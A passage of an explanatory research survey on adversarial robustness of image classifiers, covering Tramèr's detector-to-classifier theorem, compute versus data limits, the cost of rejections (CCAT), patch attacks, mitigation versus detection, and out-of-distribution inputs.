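Their detector is a practical version of the slow one in Tramèr's second theorem. It uses PGD to look for a nearby input with a different label, rather than checking every nearby input, and rejects the original input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 57%, compared with 50% for the same kind of classifier with a confidence threshold. It searched only within about 1.4/255, rather than the 4/255 of the full construction, because with a larger radius it would have rejected more than 5% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly.

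### Does computation or data limit robustness?

The check is convincing only if extra computation at inference time can't easily produce a much more robust classifier. Otherwise, a good detector might exist even though nobody can build an equally good classifier that runs at a practical speed. Tramèr argues that robustness is limited mainly by training data. Earlier researchers had proved, for a simple artificial task, that robust classification needs more training examples regardless of how much computation is available. Adversarial training had also reached 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty was generalizing that robustness to new images.

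Newer classifiers are still more robust on training images than on test images. Amini and colleagues attacked two of the strongest and measured robust accuracies of 93% to 95% on training images, but only about 74% on test images.

More computation during training does improve robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas to predict their robustness. Their best classifier took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train and beat the previous record by three points. They estimate that matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. But the slow classifier in the theorem starts from an already trained detector and uses its extra computation only to label each input, so these training results don't show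 how much that extra computation would help.

Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%. In a small test, people were also about 90% accurate, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. A detector with robust accuracy well over 90% at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that, at half that distance (8/255), is more accurate than the people in that test.

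In principle, computation can be the main obstacle to learning a robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a highly robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The theorem does not show whether an efficient algorithm could learn a robust detector for such a task. Tramèr calls these tasks unnatural and notes that human vision is both efficient and robust on ordinary images. That is reasonable evidence that efficient robust classifiers exist, but weaker evidence that a computer can learn one efficiently from labelled images.

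### When rejections have a cost

Tramèr's definition treats every rejection of an altered input as a success. Chen and colleagues show how misleading this can be with CCAT, a detection method that trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images and rejects low-confidence inputs. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5%. But changes of 0.02 or less could make it reject 99.3% of digits.

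They therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is at most αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For two classes, they prove that a detector can match the robust accuracy that a classifier has at distance

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

by rejecting everything within δε of the classifier's decision boundary. The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 0 this is ε/2, as in Tramèr's theorem. If the system must label changes of up to half the bound correctly, ε′ rises to three-quarters of ε, and the detector withstands changes only a third larger than the classifier does. At α = 1, rejection has no advantage.

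### Inputs outside the theorem

The proofs only work for distances that obey the triangle inequality. A printed patch stuck on an object can change a small area of the image by any amount, and researchers usually measure such an attack by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. That measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the theorems don't apply.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) set no limit on how far the attacker may change an input. They compare detection with mitigation, in which a system must either give a correct answer or flag the input. For classification, either kind of defence can be converted into the other with little extra computation. For example, we can turn a mitigating system into a detector by flagging every input on which its answer differs from the original classifier's. But a mitigating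 system can still flag an input instead of labelling it, so the conversion doesn't provide a fast version of Tramèr's classifier, which must always choose a label.

The comparison works because each input has only one correct label. When many answers are valid, two systems can disagree without either being wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task of this kind for which, under several cryptographic assumptions, mitigation is possible but detection is not.

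The theorem also does not cover natural OOD inputs. A photograph of a house number has no correct CIFAR-10 label, and nobody has altered it to cause a mistake. Good performance by a softmax detector on such photographs therefore implies nothing about robust classification. This may change if an attacker alters the OOD inputs. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), which studies how attackers copy a model by querying it, extends Tramèr's argument to robust OOD detection, but only for someone who also knows the labels of the legitimate data.
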